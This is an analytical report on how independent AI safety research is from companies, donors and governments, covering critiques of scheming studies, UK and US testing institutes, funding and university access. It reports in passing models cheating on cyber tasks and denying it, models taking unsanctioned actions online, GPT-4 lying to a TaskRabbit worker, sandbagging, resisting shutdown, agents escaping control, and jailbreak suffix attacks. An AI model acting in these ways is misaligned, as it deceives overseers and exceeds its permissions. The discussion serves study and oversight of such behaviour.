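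Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs, and she became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers, analysed them statistically and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. In his longest "sentence", which was sixteen signs long, Nim begged for an orange. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funders abandoned the research.

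Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on scheming. Many people have repeated the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind, but they seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and operated it for the model. In another study, researchers instructed models to answer certain questions wrongly. When the models complied, the researchers warned governments about strategic underperformance, but the result is equally consistent with the models following instructions.

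They also object to frightening cover stories. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down will sometimes finish the task. It might waver in the same way between two desserts if its instructions favoured one and other information favoured the other, but nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

Summerfield and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a "tight-knit community" of overlapping authors who expect very powerful AI soon. They don't count the authors, but their reference list provides some support for the claim, since Marius Hobbhahn is an author of three of the studies they discuss. However, a few people write much of the literature in most new research areas, and overlapping authorship doesn't show that the work is poor.

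One researcher behind several of the criticised studies publicly welcomed the review and accepted much of its criticism about anecdotes and controls, but defended experiments that look for failures, arguing that a single case can refute the claim that a model always follows its rules. That is correct, but a single case doesn't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, and estimating that requires controls. The two sides also disagreed about words such as "pretending". Summerfield and colleagues compared a model to an actor, whose crimes on stage reveal little about his own character. The researcher replied that most users meet the same role, the default assistant, so it makes sense to ask what that character wants.

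*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a later study of incidents outside the laboratory, concedes several of the same limitations, including that many experiments lack hypotheses and that they often show only that a model can scheme when someone prompts it to, not that it tends to. The study still finds the behaviour concerning. The complaint about contrived scenarios is somewhat weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although agents can break into a company without hiding a goal of their own.

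The exchange favours the rival reading to some extent, since competent critics attacked prominent work and researchers answered them on the merits. But it was a fairly gentle test, because Summerfield and colleagues had government jobs and said that they took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Terrace is a better model for a hard test, because he refuted the belief that had drawn him to the subject. His colleagues then lost their funding, which suggests that researchers who study scheming might resist a similar result for financial reasons, not just ideological ones.

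### Political attacks and disagreement within the movement

Since 2025, critics on the American right have treated effective altruism as an organised lobby. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to obtain regulation that suited it. Critics on the left have long complained that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms and leaves the companies to regulate themselves. The two groups disagree about whether the movement wants too much regulation or too little, but both tend to describe its members as all holding the same views.

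Members of these communities disagree a good deal. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about how they expected AI to turn out. The interviewer asked them not to defer to other people's opinions, and they were more divided on important questions than outsiders might assume. The sample is small and the questions changed as the interviews went on, so the study can't show how common each view is. Members also argue in public about whether to work at frontier labs or campaign against them, as Holly Elmore's dispute with Coefficient illustrates. These disagreements are evidence against a shared creed that settles every question, though members may still share answers to a few.

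Some members want hiring to depend on applicants' beliefs. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash complained about three people who had left a research organisation for work that seemed likely to speed up AI. The commenter called this very damaging to trust, asked such organisations to take more care over whom they hire, and predicted that the former employer would find it harder to raise money. The employer was probably Epoch AI, since three of its researchers left in 2025 to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work.

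If so, the prediction about money was wrong, because Coefficient's officers have since recommended a large grant for Epoch and evidently did not hold the departures against it for long. The three founders, however, turned to investors, so their case can't show whether someone with their views could have stayed and kept her colleagues' respect.

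## Government as funder, employer and judge of safety research

Researchers who want to rely on neither a company nor a circle of like-minded donors can turn to the state, which appears to have overtaken donors in spending on AI safety around 2023. In his lecture to researchers at a French state agricultural institute, Bourdieu argued that science owes much of its autonomy to public money, because scientists on public salaries do not have to sell anything. But he saw a paradox in this support, since a state that pays for science can also direct it and may pass on pressure from business.

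Public money supports autonomy under two conditions. First, competent researchers, not politicians, must decide which work deserves the money (peer allocation). In a government laboratory, scientists must similarly choose the tests and decide when to publish the results. Second, the funding must be durable, so that a new government can't easily withdraw it because it dislikes the results. Peer allocation might otherwise last only until the next election, but durable funding without peer allocation could sustain a bad programme for decades.

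| Body | Money | Who sets the agenda | Publication | Access to companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | about $80–90 million a year | its directors, within a remit from ministers | frequent but selective | voluntary agreements |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million a year, plus a loan | the Commerce Department and increasingly the White House | no reports on leading models since June 2026 | voluntary agreements |
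| ARIA (UK) | £59 million for its main AI safety programme | programme directors | mostly up to grantees | no special access |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million for its main AI safety programme | officials, advised by peer reviewers | up to grantees | no special access |
| EU AI Office | part of the European Commission's budget | the Commission, under the AI Act | no general duty to publish its tests | a legal right |

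ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American testing centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and calls the British budget almost six times as large. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

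### Grants and legal powers

The National Science Foundation used to come closest to peer allocation, because panels of scientists rated proposals and officials usually followed their advice. In August 2025 an executive order told American agencies to have political appointees review grants and to treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory only. The foundation had already cancelled more than a thousand grants that year. Its AI safety programme drew partly on money from Open Philanthropy, so a researcher with a public grant may still depend in part on a private donor.

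ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious and risky research, has unusually durable funding. The 2022 law that created it prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years, though they still set its budget. But its programme directors have wide discretion over what to fund, so a researcher has to convince one person with a strong view of the subject. The law also exempts ARIA from freedom of information requests, which makes the directors' choices harder to check.

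An agency that is legally protected from ministers can still be influenced by companies. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the Commons science committee objected that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both posts. She called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Clifford could withdraw from decisions that affect Anthropic, but this would be difficult if, as she maintains, much of ARIA's research involves AI.

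The EU AI Office is the only one of the five with a legal right to examine a company's model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to general-purpose models under the AI Act, and to fine companies that refuse. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a dangerous model. But the Commission selects the panel, and it also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry. The right of access will be more convincing once the Office has used it against an unwilling company and published what it found.

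### The Alignment Project

The UK institute also funds outside research on keeping AI systems under control through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million, and applicants could also ask for computing power. The institute recruited an advisory board that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. In February 2026 the government announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries, and said the fund had grown to £27 million.

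OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, or about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were also among the backers. OpenAI said its money would support projects the institute had selected through its existing process and would not influence the selection.

Pooling the money gives researchers some protection. OpenAI can't cancel a researcher's grant because it dislikes the results, since the institute awards the grants. But the company can decline to contribute to the next round, and the institute's staff know this when they choose topics. Much alignment theory is unlikely to embarrass the fund's backers, so the fund's existence is weak evidence that it is independent of them. The evidence would be stronger if the institute paid for a study of serious faults in OpenAI's products and OpenAI contributed again.

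### What changed with the new names

The British institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* that year, argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that researchers also had to study how people and institutions use AI. Ministers moved further from this view in February 2025, when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office.

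The institute's research changed less than its new name suggested. As science secretary, Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. The institute has since published studies of persuasion, scheming and cheating by models, topics that fall outside a narrow definition of security.

In June 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and sharply changed its instructions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to serve as industry's main contact in government, test for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

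After the US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of its best-known reports found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well have been correct, but it suited both the American government and the American companies, so it isn't evidence that the centre was independent of either.

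### The American centre since spring 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department took details of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities.

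A ban on political interference did not prevent this. The Commerce Department removed the ban from its scientific integrity policy on 19 August, about two months after the reports had stopped, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The administration may have considered the reports a security matter to which the ban did not apply. If so, the ban left much of the centre's work unprotected.

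The centre has since moved closer to the president. An executive order directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to two White House officials. In November, ABC News cited two former officials as saying that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. The centre had no permanent director because Burns's successor had resigned after a few months.

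Some people quoted in the same article feared that the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. The centre lacked influence before. Transformer reports that the centre tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government restricted it, but that the results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

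The centre still publishes some work. In October it helped write ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents escape control during training or testing, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. The same month, the company Scale AI published a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. That result is unwelcome for AI companies, although one of them, Meta, owns almost half of Scale.

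Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to establish the centre in law and raise its funding to $20 million. If the bill became law, a president could no longer abolish the centre by decree but could still choose its director.

### Findings that companies did not want

The British institute has a better record of publishing unwelcome results. In July 2026 it reported testing five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

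A later report by the institute described models acting on the live internet without permission. According to Callahan, a writer for the news site Forkast, the institute found ten incidents in 122 test runs, with 19 unsanctioned actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The count depends on how many runs each model had, and one incident can include several actions, so it doesn't establish that Mythos 5 was the worst model. The finding was still awkward for Anthropic, and supporters of a bill in Congress to require an off switch for AI systems soon cited the report.

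On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute had spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The institute's staff said the speed of progress had surprised them.

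A report that a model is very good at hacking can also serve as publicity for the company that made it. The reports on cheating and unsanctioned actions are therefore better evidence that the institute will publish findings companies dislike.

Outsiders can't tell how many such findings the institute has kept to itself. When a member of Parliament asked which companies had given the institute early access, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that it does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. To judge the institute's independence properly, outsiders would need a list of all the tests it ran and the terms on which companies may comment before publication.

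### Access as a favour

From the start, the institute has had trouble getting access to models. In 2024, a parliamentary committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The institute has no power to compel them to do so.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, weeks after the report on Mythos 5, without giving the institute access first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Pressure from the US government is a strong possible explanation, although the decision also looks like punishment for an unwelcome report. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to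 two of its models. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Perhaps the Americans had already finished reviewing that model. Correspondence between Anthropic and the White House from August would help show whether the company wanted to share Mythos 5.1 and was prevented, or was glad to have a reason not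 to.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access was restored after 17 days, but that is the time between two newspaper reports, on 24 September and 11 October. By 11 October, the institute had gone without Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks after its release, and it may still not have received the model. The minister who announced the new round of tests named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. He was confident that access would continue, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

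Voluntary access also lets a company choose its examiner. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the model from the British institute while promising "wide-ranging access" to another organisation that had investigated incidents at OpenAI. That organisation may be just as rigorous, but an examiner that knows the company can choose a rival next time has a reason to be lenient.

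### Counterweight or dependant

Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, defends public testing in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework." The institute has no model to sell and no share price that could fall when it finds a fault. It can also attract skilled people for less than the industry pays. The companies have found its work useful. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on new models list several vulnerabilities the institute discovered, and none discovered by the American centre.

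These are good reasons to prefer the institute to a company's own testers, but weaker reasons to think it independent of the government. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, according to its pages, so ministers can change its remit or budget without passing a law. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Such ties help its scientists get the government's attention, but they also make it harder to publish a result that would embarrass the prime minister.

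The institute's most prominent publication this autumn, a letter of 29 November, did not test this. In it, the directors warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their judgment that current safety techniques have "significant limitations." 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states that the institute published the letter because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked it to. He used it to argue for an international agreement he hopes to lead. The directors may have written exactly what they believed. A harder test would be a warning about a product the government had just bought for its own offices, or about a company whose investment a minister had just celebrated.

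Parliament might protect the institute from ministers, but its relations with the institute have not been smooth. The chair of a Commons committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and then proposed a date when members were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

The ABC News article compares AI testing with car safety, where American government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. They can buy the cars from dealers, so they don't need the manufacturers' cooperation. Public institutes could do more AI testing this way. The British institute already tests Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and it could test commercial models after release as an ordinary customer. But it would then learn about dangers only after the public was exposed to them, and it could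 not test a model with its safeguards switched off. That access requires either the company's consent or a law like the EU's.

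## Universities as a possible independent centre of AI safety research

A tenured professor can publish a finding that embarrasses both a minister and an AI company, and neither can dismiss her for it. A professorship might therefore make the researcher who left the frontier lab independent in practice, but only if the post were secure and gave her the power to choose her problems and the means to study them. Other people would also have to take her results seriously.

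### Secure posts

Tenure doesn't protect the positions of the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who run most of a professor's experiments. The professor usually has to pay them from grants, so if she loses her grants, she can keep her job but be unable to keep her laboratory running.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley depends on donors. Russell (2023) writes in *Progress Report* that independent donors who share its aims support the centre with gifts. One of them, Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of $11,955,246 over five years (about $2.4 million a year). That is long enough for a student to finish a doctorate, but the centre may then have to ask the same donor again. Mila in Montreal has more varied funding, since it receives money from the Canadian and Quebec governments as well as from companies.

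American public grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, although its total funding held steady. The share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%, so the average applicant now writes about five proposals for each grant instead of four. Spending also rose sharply at the richest computing departments and hardly at all at the poorest. A safety group at a rich university may barely notice the change, but one elsewhere may have to turn to a company or a donor.

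### The power to choose problems

Professors may study what they like once they have tenure, but they first have to get it. Allen and Taufer argue that when promotion depends on winning grants, academics may reasonably study what can get funded rather than what they consider most important. They base this partly on their own experience and call for surveys to test it.

Safety researchers' papers can show what they choose to study and who pays them. A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety (risks from advanced or misaligned models), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

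| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics. Interpretability made up 28% of the papers and alignment training 20%. Only nine papers were about control, which means using a model safely even if it is working against its developers. Five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault. Three were about biological risk and two were about the welfare of AI systems.

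Academics may be neglecting these topics, or the people who study them may publish elsewhere. The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears.

### Who pays for the conference papers

A related search of the first pages and acknowledgements of about 2,300 safety papers found that about 600 had a tie to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on its list. A language model checked the matches. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

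Open Philanthropy dominated the philanthropic funders on the list, but only about 5% of safety papers credited it. The share of papers with a tie to any listed organisation or funder fell from 56% (5 of 9) in 2019 to 16% (150 of 954) in 2026. Most of the growth in papers came from people outside the established safety organisations.

This may be a sign of growing independence. A researcher who has never needed Coefficient Giving's money or a job at Anthropic can criticise either organisation without much risk. If such people now write most of the papers, they probably also referee many of them, which would give the field competent judges with different funders and employers.

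However, a paper with no tie to the list may still have a funder with an interest in the result. The list doesn't track government grants or money from other companies, and company funding is common in AI research. A paper from an unlisted company would look as independent as one a professor funded herself.

The count of ties is also a lower bound, because the search covered only part of each paper and missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 share by only about two percentage points, so it can't explain the fall. The 2019 share is a bigger weakness, since one paper more or less would have changed it by 11 points.

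Some of the growth may also be relabelling. Safety has become fashionable, and a researcher who has studied the robustness of image classifiers for years can add a sentence about AI risk to her abstract. The language model read only titles and abstracts, so that sentence could be enough for it to count the paper as safety research. Someone could test these explanations by randomly sampling the 804 unlinked papers from 2026, recording every funder and employer, and checking what the authors worked on five years earlier.

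### Computing power

Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time. About 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. By comparison, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Transformer.

Allen and Taufer add that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. This partly reflects the definition of "notable". According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model can qualify if it cost over a million dollars to train or has over a million monthly users, and few university projects could meet either criterion.

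Safety researchers seldom need to train a frontier model themselves. With four GPUs they can run and modify a small model whose weights anyone may download. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that work from institutions with more total computing power tended to be cited more, but that the number of GPUs mattered only modestly and some highly cited papers came from institutions with little computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied leading language processing conferences and reached the conclusion in its title. But citation studies include only published papers, so they cannot show which experiments researchers with four GPUs never attempted.

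The main American remedy is the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models. Its pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. The money pays for coordination, training and user support rather than large numbers of chips. The programme's goals include interpretability, security and trust, but it serves every science.

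The programme also relies on companies. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and GovExec (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. Public computing also does not automatically reach poorer universities. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023.

### Access to closed models

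More chips do not give university researchers full access to a model that its developer keeps closed. They can still send prompts to a released model through an API, the interface that companies sell to programmers. A university group could therefore repeat an experiment that compares a model's answers to prompts that look like tests with its answers to prompts that don't, but it could not examine the model's internal workings or switch off its safeguards.

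Both Anthropic and OpenAI give some outsiders free API credits. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes grants of $1,000 for safety topics that the company considers a high priority. The company can reject applications without explanation. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes credits of up to $1,000 that expire after a year, and says reviewers consider whether a proposal fits the programme's priorities. Neither programme includes unreleased models. A professor who pays for the API herself avoids this selection but must follow the same rules as other customers.

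AI companies' rules on how their models may be used can get in the way of safety research. Someone who tests whether a model will help with a dangerous request may look like someone who wants that help, and the company may suspend her account. Anthropic's employees can request an exemption for outsiders who already work closely with them, which gives outsiders a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

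Larger programmes are not necessarily more useful for examining models. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics free access to its advanced models through 2027, but mainly so that they can make discoveries in their own scientific fields. OpenAI (2026) also announced a safety fellowship for outside researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI's staff, but no access to its internal systems.

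Universities sometimes delay their own researchers' access to AI tools. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes one case. Lavinda had won 25 places for a research team, but her university required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after requesting one, she had received an automatic ticket but no substantive answer. This is a single case, and the wait was short for university administration, but it shows that counting awards can overstate how many researchers have access. The paper also examined the public terms of ten academic access programmes. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it.

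### Legal protection for outside testing

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI points out that leading companies' terms prohibit outsiders from jailbreaking their models (getting them to ignore their safeguards). In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called in an open letter for a "safe harbor" for people who test models in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argued that society needs risk assessments by people without commercial ties to developers.

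*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protecting researchers who disclose flaws responsibly from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. It notes that companies could promise most of this in their contracts without waiting for a law. HackerOne, which connects businesses with people who look for security flaws, now offers a voluntary framework under which participants agree not to sue good-faith AI researchers. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI, for example, selects its own network of testers and commissions their work.

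Researchers have also sought an exemption for AI research from the ban in American copyright law on circumventing digital locks. Officials refused it in October 2024 because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from copyright, Bloomberg Law reports. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw a partial win, because the officials had clarified that common testing techniques do not violate the ban. The next exemptions will run from October 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. By the officials' reasoning, even a favourable decision would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

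### Standing and divided loyalties

Universities already have considerable standing in AI safety, and they are central to its co-authorship network. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of safety articles, with Carnegie Mellon first for highly cited articles. In the conference count, Mila led 46 safety papers and Google DeepMind 42, although the classification favoured Mila. But DeepMind researchers co-wrote 107 papers, many of them led by other institutions.

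Carnegie Mellon also provides an example of an unwelcome result. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. The team included people from Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety, so this wasn't purely university research, but the method did not require access to the chatbots' internal workings.

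Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and co-author of the paper, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became head of its safety committee. The paper evidently did not ruin his standing with the company, but his appointment made one of the academics best qualified to criticise OpenAI partly responsible for overseeing it.

Joint appointments cause similar conflicts. Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for about a decade. He left Google in 2023 so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He did not accuse Google of silencing him, and few scientists were more famous or had less to fear from an employer. A younger professor who relies on a company for half her salary and most of her computing power would probably be more cautious.

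Students bring company interests into the university too. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" and that academia has no shortage of students. Keeping them is difficult because most new AI PhDs go into industry. A professor whose students hope to work at Anthropic may hesitate to offend it, and the students may choose topics that will impress its recruiters. But graduates who learned to consider a result unfinished until it is published may bring that habit to companies, making them a little more like universities.

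### Whether universities are too slow

Many safety researchers avoid academic publishing because AI changes so quickly. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Jacob Hilton said that someone who expects artificial general intelligence to take off within two years may feel there is no time for writing. A doctorate can take six years, so on that view a student who started today would finish much too late for the work to make a difference.

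The delay caused by peer review matters less than it seems, because academics usually post their papers online before review, so rivals can start looking for mistakes immediately. Another problem with peer review is that overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT review papers for them, a practice ICML has publicly condemned.

Universities can study some AI safety questions without the newest model. Suppose a company runs a test 300 times and the model never misbehaves. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. This calculation requires no GPUs and will apply equally to next year's model. Universities can also prove theorems, study how people use AI, and check whether other people's experiments had proper controls.

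Small open models may lack abilities that make the largest models dangerous, such as recognising when they are being tested, and a professor who has to wait for a model's release cannot warn anyone about its dangers beforehand. Decisions about a particular launch therefore need testers with early access. But companies often reuse their tests, so a professor who takes a year to show that a standard test fails to detect deceptive models will be too late for one launch, though she can probably still inform the next.

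## How scientific standing is turned into political voice

A professor who shows that a standard safety test misses deceptive models can publish the result and hope that companies read it. She can also sign an open letter, testify to a legislature or give interviews. Most of the people she reaches this way can't judge her study, but they may listen because other scientists respect her. In Bourdieu's terms, she converts peer recognition into political influence.

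His model for this was Émile Zola, one of the best-known novelists in France at the time. In 1894 a French court martial convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of spying for Germany. In January 1898 Zola published "J'accuse", a newspaper article accusing named generals of covering up a miscarriage of justice. The next day the newspaper began to print a petition by writers, scholars and scientists, many of whom signed with their academic titles. A court convicted Zola of libel and he fled to England, but the case against Dreyfus slowly collapsed, and France's highest court cleared him in 1906.

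Bourdieu (1994), in *Por un corporativismo de lo universal*, defined an intellectual as someone who has authority from an autonomous world of art, scholarship or science, respects that world's rules, and uses this authority in political struggles. A poet who becomes a minister no longer qualifies, because he now speaks with a politician's authority. Bourdieu argued that greater autonomy makes scientists' political action more effective, contrary to the common assumption that they have to choose between pure work and political influence.

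### When a scientist's authority counts

A scientist's authority is independent if she would keep it after losing her employer and her funder. A company's chief executive mostly fails this test, since people listen to him because of his position. A company scientist may pass it if her rivals admire her work.

A researcher's authority should also be relevant to what she claims. The Dreyfus case depended partly on who had written a memorandum, and Zola knew no more about handwriting than his readers did. Scholars who authenticated medieval documents professionally testified at Zola's trial that the handwriting was another officer's. The court had better reason to believe them than to believe Zola, although he had made the case famous.

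A scientist can't make many public appeals if each one reduces the respect that made people listen to her. Zola, however, may have gained respect by defending Dreyfus. His novels sold so well that other writers suspected him of vulgarity, and Bourdieu thought the defence helped Zola appear independent.

According to *Literature and Cultural Politics*, a chapter of *Bourdieu and Literature*, Bourdieu hoped to solve the problem of relevance by having specialists from many disciplines act together and so cover more subjects than any one of them could. Jean-Paul Sartre, by contrast, had taken positions on every issue, and Michel Foucault wanted intellectuals to keep to their specialities. Bourdieu's international projects mostly failed. *Liber*, a book review that newspapers in five countries distributed from 1989, quickly lost its backers and was then published only in French. Such projects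 needed steady funding and a great deal of unpaid work that would bring contributors little credit.

An open letter is easy to organise because signing it takes only a minute, but the signatories don't have to work out what they disagree about.

### The letters of 2023 to 2025

| Text | Organiser | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | academics, business people, members of the public |
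| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | academics, company heads and staff |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | current and former lab staff | protection for staff who report risks | 13 current and former lab staff |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | a ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | scientists, politicians, religious leaders, celebrities |
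| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | a group of lab employees | US support for tools that could slow AI development | staff and executives of AI companies |

The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the pause letter, as did Elon Musk. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month, so he stood to gain if his rivals stopped work for six months. The letter attracted enormous publicity, but Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

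The extinction statement was a single sentence comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Having both professors and executives sign made it harder to dismiss as either advertising or academic speculation. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and about a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. But he had met the three company heads shortly before the statement appeared, so he might have held the summit anyway.

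That July, Bengio and Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee together with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Unlike readers of a signed statement, senators can ask witnesses how they know something and what they would gain from a new law. Still, Congress did not pass a general law on AI safety. In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported a California AI safety bill, but the governor vetoed it. He signed a narrower law the next year, after an expert group he had appointed published its recommendations. The experts he had chosen probably influenced him more than the famous scientists who wrote to him.

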